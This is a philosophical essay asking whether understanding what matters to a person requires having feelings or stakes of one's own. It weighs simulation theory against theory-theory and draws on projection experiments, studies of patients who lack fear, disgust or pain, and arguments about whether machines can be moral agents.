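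The observer corrects this default when it fails. If a man looking at his phone walks straight into the puddle, the observer stops treating the puddle as something the man knew about. Other corrections require considering the situation from the other person's position. A bear is more frightening to the person it is approaching than to someone watching from far away, but the watcher can allow for this without supposing that the other person is unusually timid. In another of Gordon's examples, he sees a rival for an award looking delighted beside a list of the winners. He would be pleased to find his own name there, but he automatically considers the list from her point of view.

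Gordon also suspects that much of what looks like general knowledge about people comes from this default. He accepts that people tend to avoid puddles, but doubts that he learned it by watching them. He knows no rule about whether a sprinter will run through a puddle on the track or go around it, so he consults his own conflicting desires, and the answer depends on whether he is imagining a practice run or a race.

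Gordon's account gives the stakes requirement its best psychological basis. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observers can't learn what someone wants from behaviour alone and must bring some assumptions. Gordon's account explains how people could have such assumptions without having to learn them as facts about others. A system that found nothing attractive or repellent would have no default to project, so it would have to learn them that way. Nothing in its own make-up would suggest that Mara was more likely to want to arrive early than as late as possible.

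If this argument works, it supports a requirement stronger than the any-stake requirement, namely that the assistant have valences roughly like Mara's. An assistant averse only to having its work rejected would by default expect Mara to worry mainly about rejection, and that default would be useless. The nineteen-year-old clerk probably has enough of the right valences, because he has parents and has been afraid of losing things, even if none of his relatives has ever been in hospital. The argument doesn't support the concern requirement, because people simulate their chess opponents to beat them, and the ticket tout could simulate Mara to overcharge her.

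However, Gordon prefers his account mainly because it is economical. He asks why a brain would build a theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in. This is a good question about human brains, which have to plan their own actions anyway, but it doesn't apply to a machine with no wants of its own to reuse. So the argument gives a reason to expect people to rely on their own valences, but it doesn't show that a system without valences would have no other way to get a default.

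### Thirsty people and lost hikers

Simulation theorists predict that people will sometimes attribute their own beliefs and desires to others, because it takes effort to keep them out of a simulation. One example of these egocentric errors is the curse of knowledge, in which people assume that others know what they know. Mara's brother makes the same kind of mistake when he assumes that she shares his wish to stay away.

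The philosopher Shaun Gallagher objects that if I project the results of my own simulation onto you, I understand only myself in your situation. Simulation theorists reply that people often do project themselves onto others, and that the mistakes they make are evidence that they simulate.

Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003), in *Social projection of transient drive states*, looked for mistakes of this kind using stories about stranded hikers. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) describe the experiments in *Changing Places*. In the first experiment, students read about three hikers in Alaska who had to go without food for several days after an incident with a bear. When asked to imagine what the hikers thought and felt, 79% of the students said explicitly that they had put themselves in the hikers' place.

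In the second experiment, the researchers approached people arriving at a campus gym for at least 20 minutes of hard exercise and offered them a bottle of water for completing a short survey. Some completed it before exercising and others afterwards. The survey described three hikers lost in the Colorado woods without food or water, and asked whether hunger or thirst would be more unpleasant for them. Thirst was chosen by 57% of those surveyed before exercise and 88% of those surveyed afterwards, when they were warm and thirsty themselves. The proportion who thought the hikers would regret not bringing water more than not bringing food was 52% in the first group and 82% in the second.

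The share of people who chose thirst when asked how they themselves would feel in the hikers' situation rose similarly, from 61% to 92%. In a statistical model of the results, exercise affected judgements about the hikers only through people's answers about themselves. Van Boven and Loewenstein conclude that people first predict how they themselves would react and then adjust for differences between themselves and others. This is closer to Goldman's account than to Gordon's, which requires no judgement about oneself. But the survey asked everyone about both the hikers and themselves, which may have encouraged people to keep their answers consistent. A model of correlations also can't establish which judgement came first.

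The results also bear on Gordon's claim that people do not usually project some of their own states onto others. He suggests that children acquire "export prohibitions" on pain, hunger and other bodily sensations, since one person's hunger is a poor guide to whether anyone else is hungry. The gym-goers' thirst still influenced their judgments of the hikers, perhaps because the hikers really were short of water, so the thirst affected only how bad the hikers' situation seemed.

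Similarity also affects whether people use their own states to judge another's. O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012), in *More Than Skin Deep*, found that people standing outdoors in winter overestimated how much cold would bother someone else, and that people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated how much thirst would. Both effects disappeared when the other person held opposing political views, even though political views don't affect how cold or thirsty someone gets. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, found that people projected their thirst onto others more when it was strong and they had not been able to quench it.

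The gym experiment shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which, because there were no real hikers to ask. The thirsty people may have been closer to the truth, so the experiment doesn't establish that an observer does better without needs of its own. In other experiments, researchers could check the predictions. They offered some people $5 to dance to "Super Freak" in front of a large audience, and asked others only to imagine having the choice. Across several studies of this kind, not facing the embarrassment themselves led people to overestimate how willing others would be to go through with it.

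A person's current state, whether strong or weak, can mislead them about what someone else is feeling. Because she is sitting comfortably at home, Mara's friend may underestimate how frightened Mara is, even if she has been through something similar herself. An observer that relied on records of how people had behaved in such situations would not have this problem, but its accuracy would depend on the quality of those records.

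People also draw on experiences only loosely similar to the other person's. Van Boven and colleagues asked 139 students to imagine the feelings of either Tom, who had been treated for testicular cancer, or Sheila, whose son had nearly died at birth. On a scale from −3 to +3, women rated how much they had put themselves in Tom's place at +1.27 on average, and men gave +0.98 for Sheila. About half of the students thought of a similar experience of their own, such as a bad case of flu or anger at a professor over unfair grading. This suggests that people don't need a matching stake to attempt a simulation, though the study did not measure whether their simulations were accurate.

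### Whether simulation is theory in disguise

Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation depends on theory. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and wonder what I will do when the wind blows, my answer will depend on what I know about physics. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be different. If he is right, simulation theory reduces to theory-theory, and understanding another agent depends on the simulator's knowledge, whether or not the simulator has any stakes.

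Heal and Goldman replied that simulating a person is different from simulating a bridge. Goldman argued that a simulation can succeed without any theory if its starting states and its process are the same as those of the thing it simulates, or relevantly similar. Mara's friend doesn't need to know how human decisions work, because she can make one herself.

Frank Jackson objected that she must at least assume that Mara is like her, and that this assumption is itself a piece of theory. One answer is that Mara has to be like her, but she doesn't have to know it, just as salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure whether or not anyone knows what that structure is.

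This answer protects simulation theory but makes simulation less useful to machines. If simulation works without theory only between similar minds, giving a machine stakes would not be enough to let it simulate people this way. A machine whose wants and decisions were very unlike ours would need a theory of people to know what to pretend, just as a person pretending to be a bridge needs to know how bridges behave.

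A different version of the collapse argument applies even between similar minds. Spaulding gives the example of a student who opens the classroom door, sees a guest lecturer and leaves. The student may think she has come to the wrong room, think guest lecturers are a waste of time, or dislike this one. Any of these could have made the simulator leave too. Simulation produces possible explanations, but the simulator needs knowledge about students in general or this student in particular to choose between them and to know when to stop looking for more. Most simulation theorists now accept hybrid theories, in which people both simulate and use general knowledge about minds.

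Hybrid theories give less support to the stakes requirement. If understanding Mara takes both a simulation and some knowledge of how people behave, defenders of the requirement have to show that more knowledge could not make up for a missing simulation.

### Reaching the same answer another way

Even if people always understood one another by simulation, it would not follow that understanding requires simulation, just as the fact that birds fly by flapping their wings does not mean that planes must. Whether understanding is possible without simulation depends partly on what simulation is.

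One definition of simulation is based on resemblance. In Goldman's version, one mental state simulates another if it resembles the other in some significant way and, in doing so, fulfils one of its own functions. The second condition is needed because resemblance is symmetric. Picturing a banana simulates seeing one, but not the reverse, because vision doesn't have the function of resembling mental images.

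Susan Hurley thought this definition was too broad, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her objection with Rosanna the Super-Reasoner. Lisa is looking at a yellow banana. An ordinary person who pictures a banana reuses the mechanism they see with. Rosanna produces her image by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of how vision works. Her image resembles Lisa's experience, so it qualifies as a simulation under the first definition, even though she produced it the way theory-theorists describe. Hurley therefore defined simulation as reuse, so that one state simulates another only if it comes from reusing the kind of mechanism that produced the other.

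Goldman answered that reuse isn't enough for simulation either. If I picture the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana, I reuse my visual mechanism but don't simulate her experience. The encyclopedia's definition requires both resemblance and reuse.

Suppose that Rosanna has never wanted or feared anything, but knows so much about people that she can work out what Mara wants and dreads, and how Mara would rank one loss against another. If simulation requires only resemblance, Rosanna may be able to simulate Mara without having stakes. If it requires reuse, she isn't simulating Mara, but she doesn't need to, because she still gets the right answers. On either definition, Rosanna could predict what Mara will do and explain why the morning matters to her.

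Rosanna is imaginary, though, and an imaginary person can have unlimited knowledge. The example shows that understanding people this way is logically possible, but not that anyone could do it. It is also less convincing for appreciating a loss than for predicting behaviour, because someone who thinks that appreciation requires a state resembling dread can doubt that reasoning alone would ever produce that state.

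Spaulding distinguishes between abstract and concrete replication. A calculator that adds 2 and 3 is an abstract replication of a person's reasoning, because it gets the same result by a different process. A working model rocket is a concrete replication, because it is the same type of system as a real rocket and predicts the real one's behaviour only if it reproduces the details. Spaulding argues that simulation theory should be about concrete replication, since theory-theory already allows for the abstract kind. A defender of the stakes requirement would have to show that understanding what matters to someone is more like modelling a rocket than like adding, so that an observer with different inner workings would misunderstand.

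The best reason to think that we understand other people by simulating them is that rules about people have so many exceptions. If you know that little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and he has just found one, you can infer that he is happy without simulating anything. But in some situations finding a dollar would make him miserable, and the encyclopedia suggests that we may notice them by imagining ourselves in his place. If so, we use simulation even when we seem only to apply a rule. Most people want to be with a parent who is about to have an operation, but Mara may not if her father has asked her to stay away, and no list could cover every such exception.

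This shows that a short list of rules would fail, which few theory-theorists would deny, but not that a large enough body of knowledge would. Davies also mentions the possibility that people learn by simulating while some other part of the mind gradually extracts general principles from the results. An adult could then apply the principles without simulating, even though they came from years of wanting things. If the principles can be separated from the simulations that produced them, people might be able to pass them on to a system that had never simulated anyone.

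A mind may be able to simulate others without having wants of its own. In an objection to defining simulation by reuse, Heal imagines a mind with two separate decision-making mechanisms that follow the same principles. One turns real beliefs and desires into real decisions, and the other turns imagined beliefs and desires into imagined decisions. Heal thinks the second mechanism could still simulate other people's decisions. If she is right, a mind with only the second mechanism would never want or decide anything for itself, but could still work through Mara's decision from a description of what Mara wants.

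*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton, Szlam and Fergus, 2018) describes an early system that partly achieved this. Two artificial agents played simple games in which each had a goal that the other couldn't see, and their rewards depended on both goals. In one cooperative game, each agent had a colour, and the pair did well by collecting coins of their two colours and avoiding coins of a third.

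Each agent learned, through trial and error, a policy for choosing moves according to its goal. To infer another agent's goal, an agent fed a guess about that goal into its own policy, compared the moves the policy favoured with the other agent's actual moves, and adjusted the guess to improve the match. In three games, some cooperative and some competitive, agents learned to play better when they used these estimates.

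This is simulation in the sense of reuse. The agent reused its skill at pursuing goals, and the goal it tried out did not have to be its own. It didn't assume that the other agent wanted what it wanted, so it didn't need Gordon's default. It learned its policy from rewards, so someone who counts rewards as stakes can say that it met the any-stake requirement. But these were tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals that the designers had specified, whereas in Mara's case the hard part is knowing which goals to try.

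Gordon has another argument, which does not depend on how well anyone predicts. He thinks that to see something as having a mind, and not just as a complicated object, is to see it as another "I", whose place one could imaginatively take. A system that could not do this might predict Mara perfectly and still not represent her as someone to whom things happen. The encyclopedia's reply is that a system could predict and explain what people do with a theory of their internal states, without thinking of these as the states of a subject. That is a good answer if understanding Mara means predicting or explaining what she does, but a less satisfying one if it means appreciating what the loss would be for her. Even then, Gordon's argument requires only the ability to take up another point of view, and a further argument would be needed to show that this ability requires having something at stake.

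## What happens to recognition when a feeling is missing

If people recognise fear in others by feeling a little of it themselves, someone who can't feel fear should struggle to recognise it. They should have less trouble with anger or happiness, which they can still feel. Theory-theory doesn't predict this pattern, because a person could lose a feeling and keep everything they know about it.

Feelings are often the first sign of what someone has at stake. Mara might never say that the operation frightens her, and her friend might know only from her face. If recognising fear takes a capacity for fear, an assistant without feelings would miss such signs, however much it knew about hospitals and airports.

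In 2005 Alvin Goldman and Chandra Sripada collected cases in which people seemed to have lost both the ability to feel fear, disgust or anger and the ability to recognise that emotion in faces. They argued that simulation explains these paired deficits better than theorising does. Yousefi Heris rejects the simulationist reading for all three emotions. Losing the feeling might make recognition fail, but one injury might also damage two separate abilities, or someone who had never felt fear might have learned less about it. Cases in which recognition survives without the feeling are easier to interpret, because even one shows that recognition doesn't always need the feeling.

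### Mirroring

In the early 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti and his team in Parma recorded neurons in a part of the macaque brain involved in actions such as grasping. Some of the neurons that fired when a monkey picked something up also fired when it sat still and watched an experimenter do the same while setting up the next trial. These became known as mirror neurons, and later studies found signs that human brains respond in a similar way to other people's disgust, pain and touch.

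Goldman defines a mirror mechanism as one that becomes active both when a person undergoes a mental event and when they perceive a sign of the same type of event in someone else. Mirroring is the activity that the sign sets off. It is usually automatic and unconscious, whereas Mara's friend has to decide to imagine her own father in hospital.

*Simulation is not enough* (Barlassina, 2012) describes the best-known evidence that people mirror emotions, a 2003 experiment by Bruno Wicker and colleagues. Volunteers in a brain scanner watched videos of disgusted faces and then inhaled disgusting smells. The left anterior insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, responded preferentially to both. In another study, patients reported feelings related to disgust when researchers stimulated the anterior insula electrically. *A Common Anterior Insula Representation of Disgust Observation, Experience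 and Imagination* (Jabbi, Bastiaansen and Keysers, 2008) added imagination as a third condition. The same people tasted bitter liquids, watched actors taste something and look disgusted, and read disgusting scenarios while imagining themselves in them. Part of the anterior insula was involved in all three conditions, although its connections with the rest of the brain differed.

On Goldman's account, seeing a disgusted face produces faint disgust in the observer, who classifies the feeling and attributes it to the other person. Vittorio Gallese, who worked on the 2003 experiment, thinks the observer's disgust already represents the other person's, without any need for a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual objection that feeling disgusted is a different event from judging that someone else is disgusted. A diner who feels queasy on seeing another customer's expression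 might attribute the feeling to their own food instead of to the customer.

Wicker's volunteers didn't have to say what the people in the clips were feeling, so the experiment can't show that activity in the insula helped them recognise disgust. Saxe (2009) makes this point about disgust and fear in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*. Saxe accepts that observers reuse their own emotional machinery when they see these expressions, but finds no evidence that they attribute feelings to others on that basis. They might recognise the disgust first and feel it afterwards. The philosopher Pierre Jacob has proposed a similar order for actions, in which an observer first works out what someone intends, then mirrors the movement to predict what comes next.

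Overlapping brain activity is also weak evidence that two states are the same feeling. *Ewww*, a study of the brain's response to nauseating stimuli, notes that the insula responds to much besides disgust. *Disgust Propensity, Not Disgust Sensitivity*, which scanned 142 people, found that a person's tendency to feel disgust was related to activity in the insula, the thalamus, the hippocampus and several other regions. A scan of healthy people therefore can't settle whether they recognise a feeling because they share it.

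### Reading a face

Goldman relied on two patients, NK and B, who had damage to the insula and were bad at recognising disgust in faces. Barlassina agrees with Goldman about faces but thinks the two cases are poor evidence. The researchers who studied B concluded from everyday dealings with the patient, without a test, that B no longer felt disgust. NK filled in a questionnaire, which someone could answer just by knowing what people find disgusting.

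Barlassina finds better evidence in Huntington's disease, an inherited disease that gradually damages the brain. In one study, people with Huntington's reacted abnormally to smells such as vomit and to ketchup mixed with yogurt. Their general sense of smell was as good as other people's, and they rated pleasant smells and tastes normally, so they seem to have lost disgust in particular. Several studies have found that people with Huntington's also have great difficulty recognising disgust in faces. Even people who carry the gene but have no symptoms yet can have this difficulty, and in one study it was worse in carriers whose anterior insula had shrunk more.

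These findings support the simulationists, but only for faces. In 2009 Hillel Aviezer and colleagues tested 21 people in the early stages of Huntington's disease. The patients were very bad at recognising disgust when they had to match photographs of faces to a list of six emotions. But when they saw a picture of a man holding dirty underwear away from himself, with his head cropped out, they identified his disgust about as well as healthy people did.

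Barlassina considers whether the participants could have simulated the man's disgust in some other way. On Goldman's account, imagining being disgusted would produce a trace of the feeling, so people who can't feel disgust presumably couldn't do it. They might have inwardly copied the man's posture, but no posture belongs to disgust alone. If he had been holding a pencil in the same way, he would just have looked careful. Barlassina concludes that the participants relied on their knowledge that dirty underwear disgusts people.

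The surviving ability, recognizing an emotion from the scene, is more useful for understanding stakes. A disgusted face shows that someone is disgusted, but the scene also shows what disgusts them. Similarly, Mara's friend could tell from her expression that she was afraid, but not that she was afraid of reaching the hospital too late.

Studies of fear show a similar pattern. A woman known as SM has a rare disease that destroyed the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear, on both sides early in her life. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, she couldn't identify fear in photographs of faces or draw a frightened face, although she could recognise and draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted ones. She also seemed to feel no fear, so for years she was the clearest example of a deficit in both feeling an emotion and recognising it.

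Then in 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she wasn't looking at people's eyes, which carry much of the information about fear in a face. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally. When they stopped reminding her, she didn't keep doing it, and her difficulty returned. The instruction gave her the information she needed to recognise fear, presumably without giving her the ability to feel it.

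SM can also recognise fear from people's bodies. *Spared ability to recognise fear from static and moving whole-body cues* tested her with still postures and two sets of moving figures, and predicted that she would have trouble with them. She did as well as healthy people at naming and rating the emotions, and so did a second patient whose damage was confined to the amygdala.

So SM's trouble with faces began with attention, at a stage before she could share the feeling. This gives some support to the claim, which defenders of the concern requirement need, that what moves a person affects what they notice. Most people look at frightened eyes without being told to, and the amygdala seems to be part of the reason. But telling SM to look at the eyes made up for the loss for as long as she followed the instruction. An engineer could give a machine a permanent instruction of the same kind, or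 build it to examine the whole face every time.

Barlassina has an explanation for why people with Huntington's know what disgusts people but not what a disgusted face looks like. Most people have an inborn mechanism for recognising the expression, so they never need to learn its features. When the mechanism breaks, they don't have the knowledge to recognise the expression without it. If this is right, a system that never had the mechanism could still learn the features from examples.

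People with alexithymia have feelings but find it hard to tell what they are. This difficulty is common among autistic people. In 2013 Richard Cook, Rebecca Brewer, Punit Shah and Geoffrey Bird found that people with more severe alexithymia were less precise at judging which emotion a face expressed, while the severity of a person's autism made no difference. These people could see changes in an expression as well as anyone else, but had trouble interpreting them. This fits Goldman's account, which requires observers to classify their own feelings, but a general difficulty in sorting emotions into categories would explain it equally well. That difficulty would affect judgements about oneself and others without either depending on the other.

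Ross and Atkinson (2020) note in *Expanding Simulation Models of Emotional Understanding* that much of the research on recognising emotion has used faces. This focus makes the losses look more general than they are, because both SM and the people with Huntington's did far better when they had cues other than a face.

### Recognising it quickly

A simulationist could accept that people can recognise feelings without sharing them, but still claim that sharing them makes recognition quicker and more reliable. According to one version, observers unconsciously imitate the expressions they see, and feedback from their facial muscles, or from the brain areas that control those muscles, helps them identify the emotion.

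In 2020 Gilles Vannuscorps, Michael Andres and Alfonso Caramazza tested whether recognising a facial expression requires imitating it. They studied people with Möbius syndrome, which paralyses the face from birth. People who have never been able to smile or frown are unlikely to be able to imitate those expressions, even inwardly, yet some participants recognised expressions as efficiently as people who could move their faces. This shows that imitation isn't necessary even for efficient recognition. Other participants did worse, but the syndrome also affects eye movements and often comes with other problems, so paralysis may not have been the cause.

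However, these people had lost only movements. They could still feel happy, afraid or disgusted like anyone else, so they may have felt a little fear when they saw a frightened face. The experiment counts against recognition by imitation but not against recognition by shared feeling.

Speed could still matter in practice. Someone who has to remind herself to look at people's eyes will sometimes notice too late that a person is frightened, or not notice at all. Slow recognition would matter less for an assistant with time to read everything Mara has written than it does in a conversation between two people.

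### Judging how bad it is

A person can recognise a feeling and still underestimate it. Early tests suggested that SM had trouble with frightened faces partly because she was insensitive to how intense the fear was. Pain gives a better test, because a few people are born unable to feel it. They have normal intelligence and are often covered in scars from injuries they didn't notice. Unlike people with Huntington's, they can't be relying on memories of the feeling.

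In 2006, Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer tested how people born unable to feel pain judge the pain of others. When they read descriptions of painful situations, they rated the pain about as highly as other people did. They also judged pain from facial expressions about as well. But when they watched videos of people getting hurt, with no face or cry to show how much it hurt, their ratings were lower and varied more from person to person, and they felt less upset.

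Among people who had never felt pain, those who said that other people's feelings affected them strongly judged others' pain to be greater. The researchers found no such relation among people who could feel pain. They suggested that being responsive to other people's suffering can partly make up for never having felt pain. If so, one kind of feeling partly compensates for the lack of another, and an observer with neither might underestimate pain more. But this is a correlation in a small group, and people who care about others' pain may simply have spent more time learning about it.

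In 2009 Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron scanned the brains of people born unable to feel pain while they looked at pictures of others in pain. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex responded much as they do in people who can feel pain. Researchers often treat activity in these regions as a sign that the observer is sharing the pain. But these observers had never felt pain, so the activity must at least sometimes reflect something else, such as general distress or a sense that the event is important. Similar activity in other people is therefore weaker evidence of shared pain than it might seem.

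In 2015, Markus Rütgen and colleagues temporarily reduced pain in healthy people to test how this affected their empathy. They gave some volunteers a placebo described as an effective painkiller. The volunteers then received electric shocks and watched another person receive them. Those who had taken the placebo rated both their own pain and the other person's lower, and their insula and cingulate cortex responded less to both sets of shocks. In a second experiment, a drug that blocks the brain's own opioids removed the placebo's effect on pain and empathy. The same group also found lower ratings in an EEG study.

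This is the best evidence that people use their own capacity for pain to judge how much others suffer. The researchers changed that capacity themselves, so they didn't have to rely on whatever an illness had damaged. The opioid blocker restored the volunteers' ratings of someone else's pain, which is hard to explain if they were just in the habit of giving low numbers after rating their own.

The volunteers still knew that the shocks hurt, but their estimate of how much changed, just as the gym-goers' thirst affected how bad they thought thirst would be for lost hikers. This kind of mistake could matter for Mara, because an assistant that knew she was afraid but thought the fear was mild might reasonably book the cheap flight. But an observer can correct the mistake with information about how strong the feeling is. Danziger's participants underestimated pain when they had to infer it from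 the injury alone, but rated it normally when they could see a face or read a description.

### Knowing when someone will feel it

The most serious loss would be the concept of the feeling itself. Someone who couldn't say when people feel fear wouldn't be helped by looking more carefully at faces. In *Bilateral amygdala damage linked to impaired ability to predict others' fear*, Cardinale, Reber and colleagues (2021) tested for this loss by asking people with amygdala damage on both sides of the brain to predict how others would feel in written scenarios. The patients had trouble predicting fear but not other emotions. Because the scenarios were written, poor attention to faces can't explain the result.

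In Georgetown University's *Psychology Professor Examines Relation of Fear, Empathy*, Abigail Marsh, one of the researchers who studied SM, explains that SM could generally predict when others would be angry, happy or disgusted, but not when they would be afraid. Marsh concludes that SM's brain damage took away both her experience of fear and her ability to understand it in others. Marsh's laboratory also studies psychopaths, who have a similar difficulty with fear but differ from SM in other important ways.

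This is closer to a failure to understand stakes than any difficulty with reading faces is. To predict that Mara will be afraid, someone has to see that she might lose something and that she knows it. The result is also hard for theory-theorists to explain. If ordinary talk were enough to teach a person when others are afraid, SM should have learned it, because she has spent her life among people who feel fear and talk about it.

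People with Huntington's disease, by contrast, kept most of their knowledge of disgust, enough to say what would disgust someone else. In a study that Barlassina describes, all the patients put a picture of a cockroach crawling over leftover pizza in the "disgust" category, and all but one did the same with a soiled toilet. But they tended to classify injuries and mutilation as sad or frightening, and when they had to think of disgusting situations, they came up with fewer than healthy people did and usually described immoral behaviour.

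Timing may explain the difference. Huntington's usually appears in adulthood, after years in which the person could feel disgust and learn what causes it. SM lost her amygdala very early in life. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* reports that people whose amygdala is damaged later recognise frightened faces normally. It also reports the suggestion that the amygdala is needed to acquire knowledge about negative emotions but not to use it afterwards. Davies raised a similar possibility, that people learn principles by simulating and then apply them without simulating.

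People born without pain fit this account less well, because they rated written descriptions of painful events about as well as anyone. Perhaps pain is easier than fear to learn about without feeling it. Its causes are often visible, people cry out when it happens, and parents of a child who can't feel pain have a strong reason to teach the child what is dangerous. Fear depends more on what a person expects, which is harder to see. Nobody had the same reason to teach SM what frightens people, and she may never have had much reason to study it.

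The studies also involve very few people. Damage confined to the amygdala on both sides is so rare that researchers have repeatedly tested the same few people, who differ from one another. In one pair of twin sisters with the disease, only one has trouble recognising fear in faces, perhaps because the other has more of her amygdala left or because her brain has adapted. The evidence from written scenarios is enough to show that a person can lack a working concept of one emotion and keep the others, but not that everyone who lacked the feeling would lack the concept.

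Cardinale and colleagues also found that the patients still made normal judgements about whether it was acceptable to cause other people fear. So someone can know that frightening people is wrong but be bad at telling what will frighten them. A person like this might follow a rule against frightening Mara and still tell her casually, the night before the operation, that there are no more flights.

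### What every participant still had

All of these people lacked one kind of feeling, movement or self-knowledge but had plenty of others. SM can be happy and angry. Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters* describes Maria, who has the same disease as SM and lives in her own home. She struggled to remember being unhappy, but she said she had thrown her partner out some years earlier because of his drinking, so some things clearly matter to her. The neuroscientist Jack van Honk, who studies people with the disease, calls them "kind, sweet people by nature", although they give puzzling answers on tests of moral choice.

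When one feeling is missing, a person's other feelings and wants may help. Someone who can't feel pain has probably been frightened, exhausted or humiliated, and can use these experiences to work out that people badly want to avoid pain. SM knows what it is like to want something and not get it. These patients' successes therefore don't show that an observer with no feelings or wants at all could do as well. *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* (Currie, 2026) describes ChatGPT as such an observer, without emotions, needs, interests or values, and suggests that something unable to feel any emotion might be unable to make sense of emotional concepts. None of these studies tests that suggestion, because no patient has lacked all feelings and wants.

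These failures are also hard to generalize to machines, because they happened in brains that normally use feelings to recognize feelings in others and had lost part of the system that does this. A machine that works differently might not need the missing part.

A person can lack a feeling and still have the stake it normally protects. SM has as much to lose from a snakebite as anyone else, and a child who can't feel pain is still harmed by a burn. So when SM fails to predict someone's fear, the reason can't be that she has nothing to lose. If anything, her failure counts against the idea that having a stake is enough to understand another person's fear, since she has had a stake in her own safety all her life without learning from it what frightens other people.

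A direct test would need a person with no feelings, no desires and nothing to lose who could still follow instructions and answer questions. Researchers are unlikely to find such a person, and someone with almost no desires would have little motivation to participate.

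## Whether one must have felt something to know what it means to others

Someone who has never had a migraine can learn what sets one off, how long it lasts and why people lie in dark rooms until it passes, but most of us would say they still don't know what a migraine is like. Some philosophers go further and think a creature that had never felt anything bad could not understand what it means to hurt someone. If they are right, an assistant that felt nothing could read everything ever written about fear and still not understand what Mara stands to lose.

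### Items on a list

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes this claim as part of an argument that algorithms are not moral agents. A moral agent is something that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A moral agent must understand moral reasons, such as the fact that an action would hurt someone.
2. Understanding what it means to inflict pain on someone takes experience of pain.
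3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms lack this understanding and are not moral agents.

The zombies in the title are imaginary creatures that behave just like morally competent people, giving to charity and protecting the vulnerable, but feel nothing. Suppose a woman asks one of them to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason she gave, because the zombie has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping does not know what aching arms feel like. Even if the robot had a list of things to protect, each with a number for its importance, Véliz thinks none of them would be a value for the robot.

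Véliz also says that when we think about doing something that might badly injure someone, we remember what physical pain feels like, and we may flinch. We learn something from the flinch about how bad the injury would be, and it also gives us a motive to avoid causing it. Someone could have the information without the motive if they knew exactly how much an action would hurt but didn't mind. Whether that person would understand why the hurt matters is a separate question, about valuing.

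Step 2 is less demanding than it sounds. Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, and that someone who has never been very poor can extrapolate from other kinds of suffering. Having been through something similar helps, but a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough. The nineteen-year-old clerk would easily qualify. Step 2 still differs from the any-stake requirement, because a living thing might have something to lose without being able to feel, as a houseplant does if Moore is right.

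*The human biological advantage over AI* (Stewart, 2024) adopts Véliz's premise and adds that real feeling requires a central nervous system and that nobody could manufacture one. According to Stewart, people know that murder is wrong because of how they feel when they think about what the victim went through. But killing someone painlessly in their sleep is also murder, and that victim goes through nothing. To see why it is wrong, one has to know what the person lost. Much of what people have at stake is like this. The worst part of missing the flight might be that Mara never has a certain conversation with her father, and knowing what pain feels like would not reveal that.

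### Three things to know about a pain

Suppose that the operation has gone well and Mara's father is lying in the recovery ward with a sore incision. A nurse has to decide whether to ask the doctor for a stronger painkiller, which would make him sick and confused. There are three things the nurse might know about his pain:

- what a pain like this feels like
- that it is bad for him
- how bad it is for him, compared with being sick and confused

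Knowing what a pain feels like doesn't guarantee knowing how bad it is for someone else. A nurse who recovered easily from an operation may assume that a patient who is struggling after the same one is making a fuss. A runner may enjoy the ache in her legs after a race but be alarmed by the same ache the day before one, so a friend who knows the ache well could still be wrong about whether she minds it. People can also know how bad a pain is without knowing what it feels like. Many who have never had a kidney stone know that it is much worse than a stubbed toe.

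If "what it means to inflict pain" refers to what pain feels like, step 2 is true almost by definition. But the nurse's decision depends on how bad the pain is for this patient, and so do most judgements about what someone has at stake. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that nobody can know how bad a pain is without knowing what pain feels like. The example of the woman with the sore foot doesn't support this claim, because she needs the zombie to know that standing on her foot is bad for her and that she wants it to stop, and nothing in the example prevents it from knowing both.

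A better reason to believe the further claim is that pain is bad mainly because of how it feels, so an observer who doesn't know how it feels doesn't know what makes it bad. If you hear a comedian perform in a language you don't speak, you can tell from the laughter which jokes are funny, and even how funny they are, but you would be a poor judge of which one to tell at a wedding. An observer who had never felt pain might likewise depend on groans and complaints, and judge poorly without them. People born unable to feel pain did underestimate some injuries, but a face or a written description was enough to correct their estimates.

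### A robot without consciousness

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists who can give a robot any ability they like but can't make it conscious. Semler argues that they could still build a moral agent that could act on beliefs and desires, use moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why some actions are wrong.

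Semler distinguishes the concept of pain we apply to ourselves, which includes how pain feels, from the one we apply to other people. The robot would have only the second. With it, the robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler admits that something would be missing, but points out that nobody grasps every part of any concept, and that the robot needs to grasp only enough to know what it owes people.

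Semler describes moral understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in their own words, and work out whether an action is wrong and why in similar cases. None of these abilities requires feeling anything. A robot that had them could explain why Mara should be at the hospital before the operation, and would know to change its explanation if her father had asked her to stay away.

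On appreciating how much something matters, Semler cites the philosopher Lidal Dror's work on oppression. Members of an oppressed group usually know more about how oppression works, because they have more relevant experience and more reason to learn about it. Dror argues that an outsider could, in principle, learn it too. The outsider won't know exactly what the hurt feels like, but Dror thinks the important facts are that someone was hurt and perhaps how much.

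Véliz's best answer is that everyone in these examples can feel. An outsider who learns about oppression has probably been humiliated at some point, and someone who has never been a refugee has still been frightened and has lost things. Unlike the robot, they all have feelings of their own to extrapolate from.

Semler replies that a little experience gives us only limited understanding. If Mel has been sad, it doesn't follow that she understands depression, and a depressed friend could fairly object if she said she did. Semler also points out that we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though we can't imagine what suffering is like for an octopus.

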